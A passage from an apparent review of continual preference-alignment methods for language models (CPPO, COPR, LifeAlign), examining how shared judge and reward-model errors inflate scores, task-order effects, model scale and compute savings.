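In several of these tests, the judge model was trained on the same datasets as the models it scored. These judges were GPT-J in the CPPO experiments and SteamSHP in the forum tests and COPR's question-answering task.

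Training the reward model and the judge on the same data can make a method look better than it is. Suppose the people who compared summaries tended to choose the longer one, even when it was no better. The reward model and the judge would both learn this preference. A policy that writes longer summaries would then get more reward during training and a higher grade afterwards, even if its summaries were no better.

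A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let $q$ be an answer's true quality, $s$ an error that the reward model and the judge share, and $e$ and $e'$ errors that belong to only one of them:

$$\text{reward} = q + s + e, \qquad \text{judge} = q + s + e'.$$

If these are independent and follow bell curves, choosing answers for their high reward raises the judge's score by more than it raises quality, by a factor of

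$$1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)}.$$

When the shared error varies half as much as quality does, the judge's scores overstate the improvement by 50%. The overstatement is largest for the method that optimizes the reward most effectively, which also makes comparisons between methods less reliable. DPO and COPR have no reward model, but they can learn the same error directly from the preference comparisons.

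In a continual test, a judge that learned all the tasks together may also apply preferences from task 2 to answers on task 1. A policy that applies task 2 preferences to task 1 will then appear to have improved on task 1. The preferences for two sets of Reddit summaries are probably similar enough for this to matter little, but it could hide real forgetting on tasks whose preferences differ more.

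Training the judge on comparisons that the policy never saw would remove some chance errors, but the judge would still learn the labellers' habits. DeepSeek-V3 grades from written rubrics, which avoids the most direct overlap, but its grades may not reflect the preferences in the data. A model trained only on the harmlessness task scored 45.8 on that task, while the EWC model scored 61.8 on it after learning three more tasks. High grades evidently don't depend on learning those preferences well. Qwen's score before any of this training would help, but Li and colleagues don't report it.

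### Longer sequences, larger models and real dates

Six tasks are still few for a developer who updates a model every month. *ProgressGym* has nine steps, but it tests ordinary RLHF and DPO, not methods designed to prevent forgetting. Several weaknesses described earlier would appear only over a longer sequence. For example, COPR's thresholds can loosen with each task, and LifeAlign's buffer eventually discards its oldest examples.

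Research on supervised fine-tuning suggests that testing a method on one task order isn't enough to tell whether it helps, because rankings can change with the order. In their survey, Chen and colleagues compared seven methods on the same small model, T5-Large, using a benchmark of 15 text-classification tasks. Unprotected training averaged 34.5% in one order and 55.8% in another. EWC averaged 43.2% and 46.3% in the same two orders, so it beat unprotected training by 8.7 points in the first and trailed it by 9.5 in the second.

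Some sequences may need little protection against forgetting. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) used DPO to train models with 135 million and 500 million parameters on several sources of preferences, in different orders. Changing the order affected the results about as much as repeating the same training did, and the paper reports little difference between sequential and pooled training. LifeAlign's benchmark, with its abrupt changes in answer style, is much harder, so how much a method can gain depends on which datasets the researchers choose.

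The models in the table have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models, and several of the tests updated only part of the network. The results don't show a reliable trend to extrapolate to larger models. CPPO's advantage over PPO on GPT-2 largely disappeared on Llama-7B, and LifeAlign's lead over replay ranged from 0.7 to 8.3 points among models of almost the same size.

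The tasks in the table also differ by subject, dataset or the quality being judged, but never by when people gave their feedback. In a more realistic test, people would compare answers to the same prompts over several years, and the model would be trained on each year's comparisons in turn. Bai and colleagues collected dated comparisons in weekly rounds, but over a short period and with a changing set of answers. Chen and colleagues call for evaluations over long periods and note that old test data may no longer represent how people use a model.

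### What continual training saves

Researchers often justify continual methods by the time and computation that retraining takes, but the studies in the table don't measure how much of either the methods save. Zhang and colleagues compare CPPO's time and memory only with PPO's, and find that CPPO needs slightly more of both. The useful comparison is with retraining on all the preferences, which a developer can do from the supervised model without repeating pre-training.

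For methods that train on fixed comparisons, the number of training examples gives a rough estimate of the saving. For the three tasks in *COPR*, retraining on everything after each task would take about 160,000 examples per pass over the data, summed over the three stages. Training in sequence with 5% of the old data takes about half as many, 79,000. With ten tasks of equal size, retraining would take 4.5 times as many examples as training in sequence this way. The saving is modest for the short sequences in these experiments but grows with the number of tasks.

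This estimate doesn't apply directly to PPO, where generating new answers takes most of the time. The number of answers depends on how many rounds the developer runs, not on how many old comparisons there are. More subjects probably need more rounds, but retraining time doesn't have to grow in proportion to the data.

Developers also have to weigh the computation saved by a continual method against the risk of a worse model. If the preference stage is a small part of a developer's budget, retraining may be worth the expense even when a continual method performs almost as well.

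### Independent tests and use in deployed models

Competitors have run two tests of CPPO, and no other outside tests of these three methods have turned up in the years since their publication. Chen and colleagues describe continual alignment as the least studied of the three stages of continual learning, and the benchmarks from *COPR* as small and not yet widely adopted. Their controlled comparison covers only supervised fine-tuning. They list LifeAlign as a PPO method, although it uses a variant of DPO.

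The papers on CPPO, COPR and LifeAlign report experiments but no use in a product, and Li and colleagues name deployment in live systems as a goal for future work. Companies often keep their training methods private, so these methods could be in use without any published examples. Plain sequential DPO has a documented use in the *Thomson* pipeline.
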